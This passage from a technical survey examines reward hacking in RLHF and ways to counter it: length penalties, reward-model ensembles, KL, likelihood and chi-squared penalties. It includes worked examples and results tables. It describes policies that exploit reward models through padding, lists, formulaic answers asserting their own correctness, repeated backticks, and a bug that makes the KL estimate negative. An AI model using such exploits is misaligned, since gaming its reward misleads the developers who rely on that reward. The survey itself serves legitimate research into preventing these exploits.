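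That is different from retained padding, and the evidence for substitution is thin. The declining win rate shows that the penalty did not stop overoptimisation. The refusals appear only as examples, with no count from the unpenalised policy for comparison, so it is unclear whether the penalty made them more common. It could have, since refusals are usually short. But Lamparth and colleagues' own policies became more confident, which is almost the opposite of excessive caution. If both results are substitution, the behaviour that replaces padding depends on the reward model and the starting policy, and a developer could not assume that a length penalty always leads to overconfidence.

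### Rescaling the reward

Li and colleagues argue that the trouble with a charge per token is that it pays for brevity regardless of quality. A bad answer gains as much as a good one from losing 100 tokens. Their alternative multiplies the reward instead:

R′ = R × 1/(1 + α × ℓ/ℓ̄),

where ℓ is the response's length, ℓ̄ is the average length of the group of responses to the same prompt, and α sets the strength of the correction.

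Suppose α is 0.33 and the group averages 400 tokens. Cutting a response from 600 tokens to 200 raises the multiplier from 0.67 to 0.86, if the group average stays the same. A good response with a reward of 0.9 gains 0.17 from the cut, while a bad one with a reward of 0.1 gains only 0.02. Because the formula uses relative length, it penalizes a long response less when the group's other responses to the prompt are also long.

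The formula penalizes length only when rewards are positive. If R were −1, the longer response would score −0.67 and the shorter one −0.86, so the correction would encourage length. In their chat experiments, Li and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the score of a reference response and passing the difference through σ, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

The multiplier protects against short, bad answers only when a group contains both better and worse responses. If every response in the group has the same positive reward, that reward cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A group of equally bad responses then produces exactly the same push towards brevity as a group of equally good ones.

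Li and colleagues use a short trial to choose α. They pick the largest value for which a hypothetical response with the group's highest reward and average length would still score at least the group's average in 99.9% of cases. This gave 0.33 for maths and 0.00133 for chat, probably because rewards within a chat group are much closer together.

With such a small α, adding a response's worth of tokens lowers R by about 0.0013. When a response scores the same as the reference, one more point from the reward model raises R by 0.23, so length hardly matters. When it already scores six points higher, another point adds only 0.0016 because σ flattens out, so length matters about as much as the reward model's score. This would explain why Li and colleagues saw responses first grow longer and then shrink during training.

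They trained two sizes of the Qwen3 model with the same Skywork reward model that Lamparth and colleagues used. Two benchmarks, on which a language model judges the answers, gave these results:

| Model and training | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before RLHF | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Plain GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
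| Rescaled GRPO | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, before RLHF | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Plain GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Rescaled GRPO | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

For the larger model, rescaling raised the Arena-Hard-Auto score by 15.6 points with almost no change in response length, while plain GRPO doubled the length and produced a slightly smaller gain. Unlike the AlpacaEval scores, the Arena-Hard-Auto scores do not control for length. Language-model judges tend to prefer longer answers, so the Arena-Hard-Auto scores probably understate the advantage of the shorter policy. The scores have no error bars, and the difference of 0.1 between the two trained 4B models is negligible.

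The results for the multiplicative penalty are the best evidence here that a length correction can remove a large exploit and keep the gains from RLHF. It is less clear that multiplication is the reason. Li and colleagues report that a per-token penalty reduced the task reward at every strength they tried. In chat training, a version that penalized only responses above a reward threshold did worse than plain GRPO at every threshold they tested. But the successful method also used relative lengths and a carefully chosen α, and the benchmark table has no results for a per-token penalty tuned as carefully.

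The results are compatible with those of Lamparth and colleagues because the starting points were so different. Li and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 tokens per response in chat training, and plain GRPO made responses much longer. Their correction brought the larger model's responses back to about their original length. In the Llama experiment, responses had barely grown, and the penalty pushed them to 11% below their original length.

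Li and colleagues also did not report the features that would reveal substitution. Their chat evaluation did not measure stated confidence, calibration, sycophancy, refusals or stock phrases, and did not test factual accuracy separately. They tested accuracy on maths and code, but on other models, trained with rewards for verified answers. A judge that compares whole responses could miss the error in a confident wrong answer and score it higher, so the higher scores are compatible with some increase in overconfidence. Giving the rescaled Qwen3 policies the same trivia test as the Llama policies would show whether they became more overconfident.

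## Penalties on disagreement between reward models

Developers train several reward models on the same preferences and lower the reward for a response when the models' scores for it diverge. Unlike a length penalty, this doesn't require anyone to identify the exploited feature in advance, so in principle it also discourages exploits that nobody has noticed yet.

### Ways to combine several scores

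Suppose J reward models give a response the scores R₁ to R_J. Let R̄ be their average and V = (1/J) Σⱼ (Rⱼ − R̄)² their variance. Four rules for turning the scores into one reward are common:

- mean: R̄
- minimum: the lowest of the J scores
- mean minus standard deviation: R̄ − λ√V, usually with λ = 1
- mean minus variance: R̄ − λV.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues tested a standard-deviation penalty. The mean does not penalize disagreement, because two responses with the same average score earn the same reward even if the models agree on one and disagree strongly on the other.

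Disagreement between reward models suggests that their scores are unreliable. On responses unlike the preference data, a reward model's score depends partly on accidents of training, such as the initial weights, which differ between models. Eisenstein and colleagues measured this effect by having each 3-billion-parameter reward model pick the best of 64 summaries. On average, the chosen summaries beat a random one by 2.21 points when scored by the model that picked them, by 1.96 when scored by models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed, and by 1.68 when scored by models with different pretraining. About a quarter of the apparent gain therefore disappeared when a differently pretrained model scored the summaries.

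A response's distance from the reward models' training data can also serve as an uncertainty signal, but disagreement does not necessarily increase with that distance. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three policies with different degrees of caution. The most cautious policy wrote the responses closest to the reward models' training data, yet three reward models disagreed most about those responses. With only three policies, this could easily be chance.

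The scores also need a common zero point, because under the Bradley–Terry model each reward model's scores for a prompt can all be shifted by an arbitrary constant. These constants don't affect how the mean ranks the responses, but they can change which model gives the lowest score and how large V is. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a term to reward-model training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

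Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive three of the rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who shifts weight from the high scores to the low ones and pays a KL penalty, with weight β, for doing so. The worst average that the adversary can produce is

−β log[(1/J) Σⱼ exp(−Rⱼ/β)].

The formula approaches the mean as β grows, because the adversary can change less, and approaches the minimum as β shrinks to zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula equals R̄ − V/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

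For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the β from the policy's KL penalty here, but they note that the two values need not match. The choice of β matters a lot. Coste and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.01 in most of their main PPO runs. The formula would then give a λ of 50, but they used 0.5 for best-of-n and 0.1 in one of their PPO comparisons. V is also hard to estimate with few models. Even for normally distributed scores, the typical error in a variance estimated from five models is about 71% of the true variance.

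Every extra reward model requires more memory and computation, and some researchers have looked for measures of uncertainty that need less of both. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) penalises uncertainty estimated with a single reward model. With a penalty weight of 0, PPO did about as well as with an ordinary reward model. A weight of 10 gave the best results, and at 50 the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

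### Five reward models and three responses

In an invented example, five reward models score an honest response, a response that exploits an error in only the first model, and a response that exploits an error shared by all five. The true reward is 1.0 for the honest response and 0.2 for each exploit.

| | Honest response | Exploit of one model | Exploit of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five scores | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 3.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.0, 2.0 |
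| First model alone | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.90 |
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.86 | −0.30 | 1.94 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0.99 | 0.19 | 2.00 |

The first model alone would rank its own exploit highest. Averaging already puts that exploit below the honest response, and subtracting the standard deviation widens the gap from 0.20 to 1.16. The penalty would matter more with a larger error. If the first model had given the exploit 5.0 points, the mean would have been 1.20, above the honest response, but the mean minus the standard deviation would have been −0.70.

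All four ensemble rules rank the exploit shared by all five models highest. The standard-deviation penalty slightly widens its lead over the honest response, because the models' scores for the exploit vary less. The exploit loses 0.06 points and the honest response loses 0.14. If the three responses are equally likely under the reference policy and β is 0.5, the optimal policy for the mean gives the shared exploit 82% of the probability and the honest response 11%. With the penalty, they get 89% and 10%. Most of the probability that the penalty takes from the other exploit goes to the shared one. Expected true reward is 0.29 for the mean and 0.28 with the penalty, compared with 0.47 for the reference policy.

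Suppose all J models would otherwise give a response the same score, and an exploit raises m of those scores by s points. The mean rises by sm/J and the standard deviation becomes s√(m(J − m))/J. With λ = 1, the reward therefore rises only if m is more than half of J. With five models, an exploit that raises one or two scores lowers the reward, while raising three scores increases it by 0.11s and raising four increases it by 0.4s. Under the minimum rule, an exploit has to raise all five scores to increase the reward.

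The variance penalty instead grows with the square of s. With λ at 0.5, fooling one model out of five changes the reward by 0.2s − 0.08s², so the exploit raises the reward if s is below 2.5 and lowers it if s is above 2.5.

Subtracting the standard deviation can also penalise real improvements. If a response is better in a way that raises the scores of only two of the five models, it receives the same penalty as if those two scores were wrongly high.

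### Shared and individual error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement misses the shared exploit. In the simplest version of their model, the score from reward model j is

Rⱼ = q + c + uⱼ,

where q is the true reward, c is the shared error and uⱼ is the model's individual error. Across the possible responses to a prompt, the errors average zero and are independent of one another, and every uⱼ has the same variance, Var(u).

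The ensemble mean is q + c + ū, where ū is the average of the individual errors. Independent errors partly cancel, so ū has a variance of only Var(u)/J. The shared error does not cancel, and the error of the mean therefore has variance

Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Disagreement depends on the differences Rⱼ − R̄. Since q and c appear in every score, they drop out of these differences and leave uⱼ − ū. The expected value of V is

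((J − 1)/J) × Var(u).

This doesn't contain c. It equals the amount by which averaging reduces the error variance, from Var(c) + Var(u) for one model to Var(c) + Var(u)/J for the ensemble. So on average, the penalty measures error that taking the mean has already removed.

A penalty can still help if disagreement on a response helps predict the error left in its mean score. But if the individual errors are normally distributed with the same variance for every response, V is independent of ū, and subtracting V only adds noise. The penalty is useful when some responses have much larger individual errors than others, as unfamiliar ones probably do, or when the large errors are mostly overestimates, as when a response exploits one of the models.

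How much an ensemble gains over one model depends on ρ, the correlation between two models' errors, which here equals Var(c)/(Var(c) + Var(u)). The error of the mean has the same variance as if the ensemble contained

J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

models with fully independent errors. With ρ at 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than two. Afrin and Shihab estimated an effective size of about 1.5 for a panel of four real evaluators. They measured the errors against another learned model, which makes the estimate uncertain. That model's own random mistakes look like shared error in the panel and lower the estimate, while any mistakes it has in common with the panel cancel out and raise it.

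Optimisation makes the remaining error more harmful because it selects for overestimates. Suppose best-of-n picks the response with the highest mean score, and the error of that mean has variance v and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The chosen response's error cannot exceed the largest of the n errors. For any positive t, exp(t × largest error) is at most the sum of exp(t × error) over all n responses, and each term in that sum averages at most exp(t²v/2). Taking logarithms shows that the largest error averages at most (log n)/t + tv/2. The best choice of t gives

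√(2v log n).

The chosen response is also worse than the best of the n by at most twice this amount on average.

Suppose each model's errors have a variance of 1, half of it shared. With 64 samples, the limit is 2.9 points for one model, 2.2 for five and 2.0 for infinitely many. With 4,096 samples, even the infinite ensemble has a limit of 2.9, the same as a single model with 64. The ensemble reduces the overstatement for any number of samples, but drawing more samples can undo the reduction.

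These are upper limits rather than predictions, although the largest of n independent normal errors grows at this rate. They also assume that the spread of the errors stays the same throughout the search. Afrin and Shihab warn that this assumption can fail while the policy is being trained, since the policy may move to responses where the errors are larger.

### Why the scores cannot reveal shared error

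Developers might hope to find some cleverer function of the scores that detects shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove that none exists without further assumptions or outside evidence. Take any quantity h that varies between responses and averages zero. Now imagine a second world in which the true reward is q + h and the shared error is c − h. Every reward model gives

(q + h) + (c − h) + uⱼ = q + c + uⱼ,

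which is the same score as before. The means, the disagreements and every other statistic of the scores are identical in both worlds, even though the true rewards differ.

In the example, all five models score the last response close to 2.0. They would give the same scores whether it was an excellent response worth 2.0 or an exploit worth 0.2. A human label or a program that checks the answer could tell the two cases apart, but a sixth reward model could do so only if it did not make the same mistake.

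### The early experiments

The first studies of ensembles in RLHF reached different conclusions. Coste and colleagues used the method of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. They trained five small proxy models on identical data with different random seeds. In half the experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human labellers.

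The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With noisy labels, optimising the ensemble's mean reward eventually lowered true reward, but using the minimum or the variance penalty did not. Ensembles ended with true reward about 30% above that of the average single model with clean labels, and about 75% above it with noisy ones.

With PPO, taking the minimum reward across the models or penalizing their variance reduced the decline in true reward, but Coste and colleagues had to add a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 to stop it. With a single reward model, they needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final reward. The variance penalty also kept the policy on outputs where the reward models agreed. With noisy labels, the variance between the models' rewards rose to roughly 2.5 times its original value when the policy trained on the mean reward, but to only about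 1.2 times with the penalty.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. They could then compare ensembles of five reward models built from the same pretrained model with ensembles of five built from different ones.

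On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and their summaries, the largest reward models chose the best of 64 summaries. A still larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with summaries from the policy before RLHF. It preferred the chosen summary 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the choice, 87.3% when the choice was based on the mean score of five models with shared pretraining, and 90.0% when the five had different pretraining.

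Eisenstein and colleagues inspected the policies' output and found several hacks that the ensembles did not prevent. In the human preference data for a dialogue assistant, about 8% of responses were lists, and labellers chose lists about as often as they rejected them. After RLHF on the ensemble's mean, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the original. When the policy was rewarded for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

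Three of the five reward models also pushed lists to about 50% when used alone. If those three overrated lists and the other two neither rewarded nor penalized them, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean would still leave a small reward for lists, while using the lowest of the five scores would remove it. The experiment did not test this, because it tracked lists only when the reward was the mean score.

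The models that Coste and colleagues combined all shared their pretraining, which was the weaker arrangement in the other study, so greater diversity doesn't explain why the two studies differ. The source of the labels is a more likely reason. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the same large reward model produced the labels and measured the true reward. If it overrated lists, the proxies would learn to overrate them too, and the final measurement would count the lists as an improvement, so this design can't detect a bias that passes through the labels.

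The errors that did appear came from small models, limited data and randomly flipped labels. Random flips favour no particular feature, and the reward models disagreed much more when the labels contained them. An ensemble can reduce this kind of error. But human labels can also contain consistent preferences, such as the slight one for length, and every reward model learns these.

Coste and colleagues also sampled the responses in their preference data from the model the policy started from, so the reward models at first scored text similar to their training data. In the other study, the assistant data came from a much larger language model. Training ran for 3,000 PPO steps in one study and 20,000 in the other. Neither study varied these factors separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

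### Averaging compared with an explicit penalty

Much of the benefit that these studies attribute to ensembles comes from averaging alone. When Eisenstein and colleagues used best-of-n with the largest reward models and different pretraining, the explicit penalty did slightly worse than the plain mean on both tasks:

| Reward | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
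| Mean of five | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

On the assistant task, the penalty erased about half of the gain from averaging. With the smallest reward models, the penalty did slightly better than the mean on summaries (73.1% against 72.1%), perhaps because small models make larger individual errors.

The PPO runs are a harder test because the policy moves further from the reference. The next table shows the larger reward model's average score for assistant policies trained on the smallest reward models (220 million parameters), at two values of the KL weight β.

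| Reward | β = 0.05 | β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Shared pretraining, mean | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Shared pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Different pretraining, mean | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Different pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Every policy became worse when β fell, including those trained with the penalty. The penalty helped slightly when the reward models shared their pretraining, but it doubled the loss, from 0.53 to 1.06, when they did not. The results have no error bars, so these differences may be partly due to chance. With reward models of 3 billion parameters and different pretraining, lowering β further to 0.01 did no visible damage with either the mean or the penalty, and their scores were almost equal (2.65 and 2.69, respectively).

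These scores may be too favourable to all the ensembles, since the evaluating model was trained on the same human preferences as they were. Evaluation by PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those preferences, showed more overoptimisation in the largest models' PPO policies.

Later comparisons have not shown a clear advantage for the penalty either. Afrin and Shihab used five evaluators to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. Choosing by the plain mean gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, while the minimum and an uncertainty penalty each gave 10.8%, a difference of one problem. The small language model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the test had little power to detect a difference between the rules.

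*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) compared the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty in PPO, using four reward models that differed only in their seeds. The paper's own method trains one reward model with several specialised parts and then merges the parts. The better merged models generally reached a higher true reward, again measured by a larger reward model, than all three ensembles. The mean was the only ensemble rule that the paper reports crossing the curve of the weakest merged model. But the ensembles' reward models were poor to begin with, and on one set of human preferences all three ensembles were right only about 55% of the time.

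The best evidence for an explicit penalty is therefore the noisy-label experiment by Coste and colleagues, in which averaging failed under best-of-n but the penalty did not. The penalty seems most useful when individual reward models make large errors, which fits the theory. None of these studies shows that the penalty removes an error shared by all the reward models.

### Evaluators from different model families

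Reward models pretrained with different seeds still have the same architecture and similar data. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, instead combined evaluators from different model families. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They gave an evaluator each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and used the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes" as the reward. They did not give any evaluator the correct answer.

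At first the policy served as its own evaluator, and its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer or stating that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy collapsed again late in training while the reward kept rising. The policy had found wrong solutions that most of the evaluators accepted.

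This was a plain average with no separate disagreement penalty, but averaging logarithms already penalizes disagreement. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the average reward is −1.16. If all four give it 50%, the average is −0.69. One confident "No" therefore lowers the reward more than uncertainty from all four evaluators, yet the policy still learned to raise the reward without solving the problems. One limitation is that the policy was one of its own evaluators, so a quarter of the reward came from a model that changed during training.

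Giving the evaluator correct answers worked better than adding evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts included the true answer in the evaluator's instructions for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable throughout the long training run. With 1%, it fell only slightly. In these tests, the policy was its own sole evaluator, and the answer to each problem was a single number. To use this method for advice or fiction, someone would first have to supply trustworthy judgements for that 1%.

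## Penalties on text the reference model finds unlikely

Flagging responses that the reference policy would rarely write requires no extra reward models or list of behaviors to penalize. Many RLHF runs already discourage such responses with a KL penalty, which is easy to confuse with a direct penalty on unlikely text.

### Two penalties with different optima

For a single response, the KL penalty subtracts β log(π/π_ref), while the direct penalty subtracts −λ log π_ref, which depends only on the reference policy. The direct penalty therefore lowers the reward even when the policy is identical to the reference.

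Over the policy's own responses, −log π_ref averages KL(π ‖ π_ref) + H(π). Here H is the entropy, the average of −log π, which is larger when the responses are more varied. Adding the direct penalty to the usual objective therefore gives

(average of R) − (β + λ) × KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ × H(π).

The direct penalty strengthens the KL penalty and also penalises variety. Its effect on the optimal policy follows from replacing R with R + λ log π_ref in the usual formula:

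π* ∝ π_ref × exp((R + λ log π_ref)/β) = π_ref^(1 + λ/β) × exp(R/β).

With the KL penalty alone, a response that is ten times as likely under the reference policy as an equally scored alternative gets ten times the weight. Adding the likelihood penalty with λ equal to β increases this to a hundred times.

Suppose the reference policy gives a stock answer 10% of the time and 90 more specific answers 1% of the time each, and all get the same reward. The KL penalty alone leaves these probabilities unchanged. Adding a penalty on unlikely text, with its weight λ equal to the KL weight β, raises the stock answer's probability to 53%. The chance that two independent samples are identical rises from 1.9% to 28%. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also uses this chance as a measure of concentration.

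The preference data may already favour typical text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typicality bias, in which human annotators prefer familiar text to novel text. A reward model that learns this bias scores typical text higher, and the penalty on unlikely text then adds to that advantage.

Repetitive text also tends to incur little penalty, because once a phrase has appeared several times in a row, a language model usually gives the next repetition a high probability. Even the KL penalty may be weak against repetition. *StackLlama*, a guide to training a Llama model on Stack Exchange questions, describes sudden jumps in reward from a policy that mostly repeated the three backticks that mark a block of code. The reward model had learned that answers with code usually rank higher. According to the guide, this happened fairly rarely and the KL penalty should generally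 counteract it. But the reference policy would probably also continue a long run of backticks, in which case only the first few would incur a large penalty.

The direct penalty also favours short responses, because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, none of which is positive. If the average token has a log-probability of −1, the penalty subtracts 100λ points per 100 tokens, so a λ of 0.08 would match the heavier length penalty in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment.

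Dividing by the number of tokens removes this incentive but creates the opposite one, to pad answers with predictable text. If a 50-token answer has an average log-probability of −1.5, adding 50 predictable tokens that average −0.1 raises the overall average to −0.8 and so reduces the penalty.

### When the KL estimate turns negative

A true KL divergence is never negative. Training code often estimates it by summing log π − log π_ref over the tokens of sampled responses. This sum can be negative for a single response, but its expected value is at least zero as long as the policy's own probabilities generated the responses. The *Training FAQ* for TRL, Hugging Face's reinforcement learning library, explains how common generation settings break this condition. TRL subtracts β times the estimate from the reward, so a negative estimate increases the reward.

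One such setting is top-k sampling, which discards all but the k most likely tokens at each step. Suppose k is 1 and the reference policy gives the most likely token a probability of 0.9. The trained policy lowers this to 0.1 and raises all the other tokens in proportion. If there are enough other tokens, the sampler still picks the same one, because it remains the most likely. The estimated divergence for that token is log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, although the true divergence at that step is about 1.8. With β at 0.1, a 200-token response made of such tokens gains about 44 points with no change to its text, and longer responses gain more.

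A minimum length causes a similar problem. The sampler ignores the token that ends a response until the response is long enough. A policy can put 99% of its probability on that token, which leaves only 1% for all the others. Each token that the sampler then draws has a probability about 100 times lower than it would otherwise have, so the estimate drops by about 4.6 per token. (The FAQ has the policy lowering the end token's probability, but that would make the estimate positive.)

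Hugging Face warns in its FAQ that exploiting such a bug can be much easier than learning the reward function. It recommends sampling from the full distribution with no minimum length, and reports that these settings usually avoid the problem. The FAQ has no figures on how often policies exploit the bug.

A true divergence is never negative, so an average that stays negative is an obvious sign of error. An estimate that is too low but still positive is harder to notice. Summing over the whole vocabulary at each step, instead of using only the sampled token, would prevent negative values.

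### What the early experiments found

Even an accurate KL divergence is a poor measure of how much a policy has exploited its reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, best-of-n with 60,000 samples per prompt reached a divergence of only about 10. PPO without a KL penalty needed far more divergence to reach a similar degree of optimisation or overoptimisation, and its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Gao and colleagues note that a small, well-targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence, and that other changes add divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward.

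At a given divergence, Gao and colleagues' KL penalty raised the proxy score but not the true reward, so they set the penalty to zero in all their other PPO experiments. They could not explain why PPO's own limit on the size of each update seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty.

Some later training runs have kept only a very weak KL penalty. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists a weight of 0.001 among the GRPO settings for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason. At that weight, a divergence of 10 lowers the reward by 0.01 points.

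### Rare responses with enormous scores

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a KL penalty offers almost no protection against some kinds of error. They write the proxy score as the true reward plus an error. A score is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. When the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

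Such a policy usually behaves like the reference policy, but with probability 10/t it gives a response that scores above t. This raises the average score by about 10 points or more. The table compares the penalty for two kinds of score: a heavy-tailed score, which exceeds t with probability t^(−3) under the reference policy, and a light-tailed score, which exceeds t with probability e^(−t).

| Threshold t | Share of responses above it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
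|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the penalty goes to zero as the threshold rises. In the second row, 99.99% of the responses are ordinary ones from the reference policy, so the true reward hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues assume that the true reward has light tails, so the rare responses cannot be good enough to raise its average much.

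The result covers language models because each new token extends the text and the reward depends only on the finished response. It doesn't require the error to be independent of the true reward. But it only proves that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both keep growing, and true reward might then grow too. The usual formula for the optimal policy doesn't apply, because with heavy tails Z(x) is infinite for every β and no optimum exists.

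With light tails, a limit on the KL divergence also limits how far the average score can rise. Kwa and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent, scores vary continuously, and true reward has no upper limit.

Independence is a strong assumption, and they say that it seems to fail in practice. One of their examples shows why it matters. Quality follows a standard normal distribution. The error has a variance of 4 for responses within one standard deviation of average quality, and every other response has no error. This error has light tails and averages zero at every level of quality. But as selection on the score gets stricter, average quality approaches 1 instead of growing without limit, because the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses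 with large errors. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but selection still favours the best responses within the band, so the limit is its upper edge.)

To see which case applies to real reward models, they tested Starling, which has 7 billion parameters, and a smaller model with 1.4 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens also looked roughly normal, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

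Random samples reveal little about extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model. Its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02 points, at a large KL divergence of 13.4 from the chat model.

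These results cover only two reward models, and the search tried a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. They also describe the tails of the score, which make light-tailed error likely but do not prove it. If the error is light-tailed, heavy tails can't explain the decline in true reward that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the decline happens because the error depends on the true reward. Capping the reward would rule out the catastrophic case but not ordinary hacking, such as the exploits in the earlier worked examples, which all had modest scores.

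### A penalty based on chi-squared divergence

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to the KL penalty, but according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many disappear in the next generation of models. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) suggests the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average of π/π_ref over the policy's own responses, minus 1. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it rises much less when the policy makes a rare response common. Between the table's two rows, the heavy-tailed policy's KL divergence drops from 0.15 to 0.0024, while its χ² rises from about 100,000 to about 10 million.

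The χ² penalty comes with a guarantee. Subtract the reference policy's average from both the proxy and the true reward, divide each by its standard deviation under that policy, and let r be their correlation there. The rescaled proxy equals r times the rescaled true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder. This remainder has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average of the remainder by more than √χ². Rearranging gives

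gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √(1 − r²) × √χ²].

If the right-hand side is positive, the policy is better than the reference. The proof requires that r is positive, the variances are finite, and the policy never writes a response with zero probability under the reference policy. It does not require light tails or independent errors.

However, the condition is hard to meet. When χ² is 1, no policy can raise the proxy by more than 1 standard deviation, and the guarantee applies only if the policy raises it by at least 0.87 standard deviations when r is 0.5, or 0.44 when r is 0.9.

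The right penalty weight also depends on r, and nobody can calculate r without knowing the true reward. Developers could estimate it by having people rate a sample of the reference policy's responses, which remain the same throughout training. Laidlaw and colleagues instead tried a range of weights and reported the best result for each method. In their RLHF experiment, a small reward model supplied the proxy and a larger one the true reward. These are medians and standard deviations over five runs:

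| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Reference | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 ± 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| χ² penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse. The χ² policies did slightly better and varied less between runs, but the difference of 0.13 is small compared with the variation among the KL runs.

In theory, χ² and KL penalties differ most on very rare responses. With a penalty of λχ², the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability by a factor that rises linearly with the score, rather than exponentially as with KL. The factor is also linear for √χ², which Laidlaw and colleagues penalise. The earlier one-in-a-million response, with its 5-point lead in score, reached about 2% with a KL weight of 0.5, but it reaches only six in a million with a χ² weight of 0.5. The χ² penalty suppresses a rare excellent answer just as strongly as a rare exploit.

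For single chatbot replies, the two models' probabilities give the ratio π/π_ref directly. In tasks with many steps, such as controlling traffic, Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often each policy reaches each situation, and they train a classifier to estimate the ratio of those frequencies. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that the original method updated the classifier too few times per round. The penalty, though correct in theory, was therefore computed from inaccurate estimates, and policies still reached situations that the reference policy never did. Training the classifier for longer greatly reduced this.

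Liu and colleagues also derive the exact worst case for a true reward with correlation r to the proxy:

gain in true reward ≥ r × (gain in proxy) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (gain in proxy)²).

This bound guarantees a larger improvement than the earlier one under the same condition. With r at 0.5, χ² at 1 and a proxy gain of 0.95, it guarantees 0.20 standard deviations instead of 0.17. In the experiments, policies trained on this bound had the best worst-case reward, as expected, since training optimised that quantity. Their true reward was only competitive with that of the other methods.

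### Distance inside the reward model

A paraphrase can be far less likely than the original sentence and mean the same thing, yet both divergences count the change. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* avoids this by measuring distance inside the reward model. The reward model compresses each response into a vector s and calculates the score from that vector alone. Its training favours vectors that predict human preferences and penalises any other information about the text. The penalty is γD, where

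D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)).

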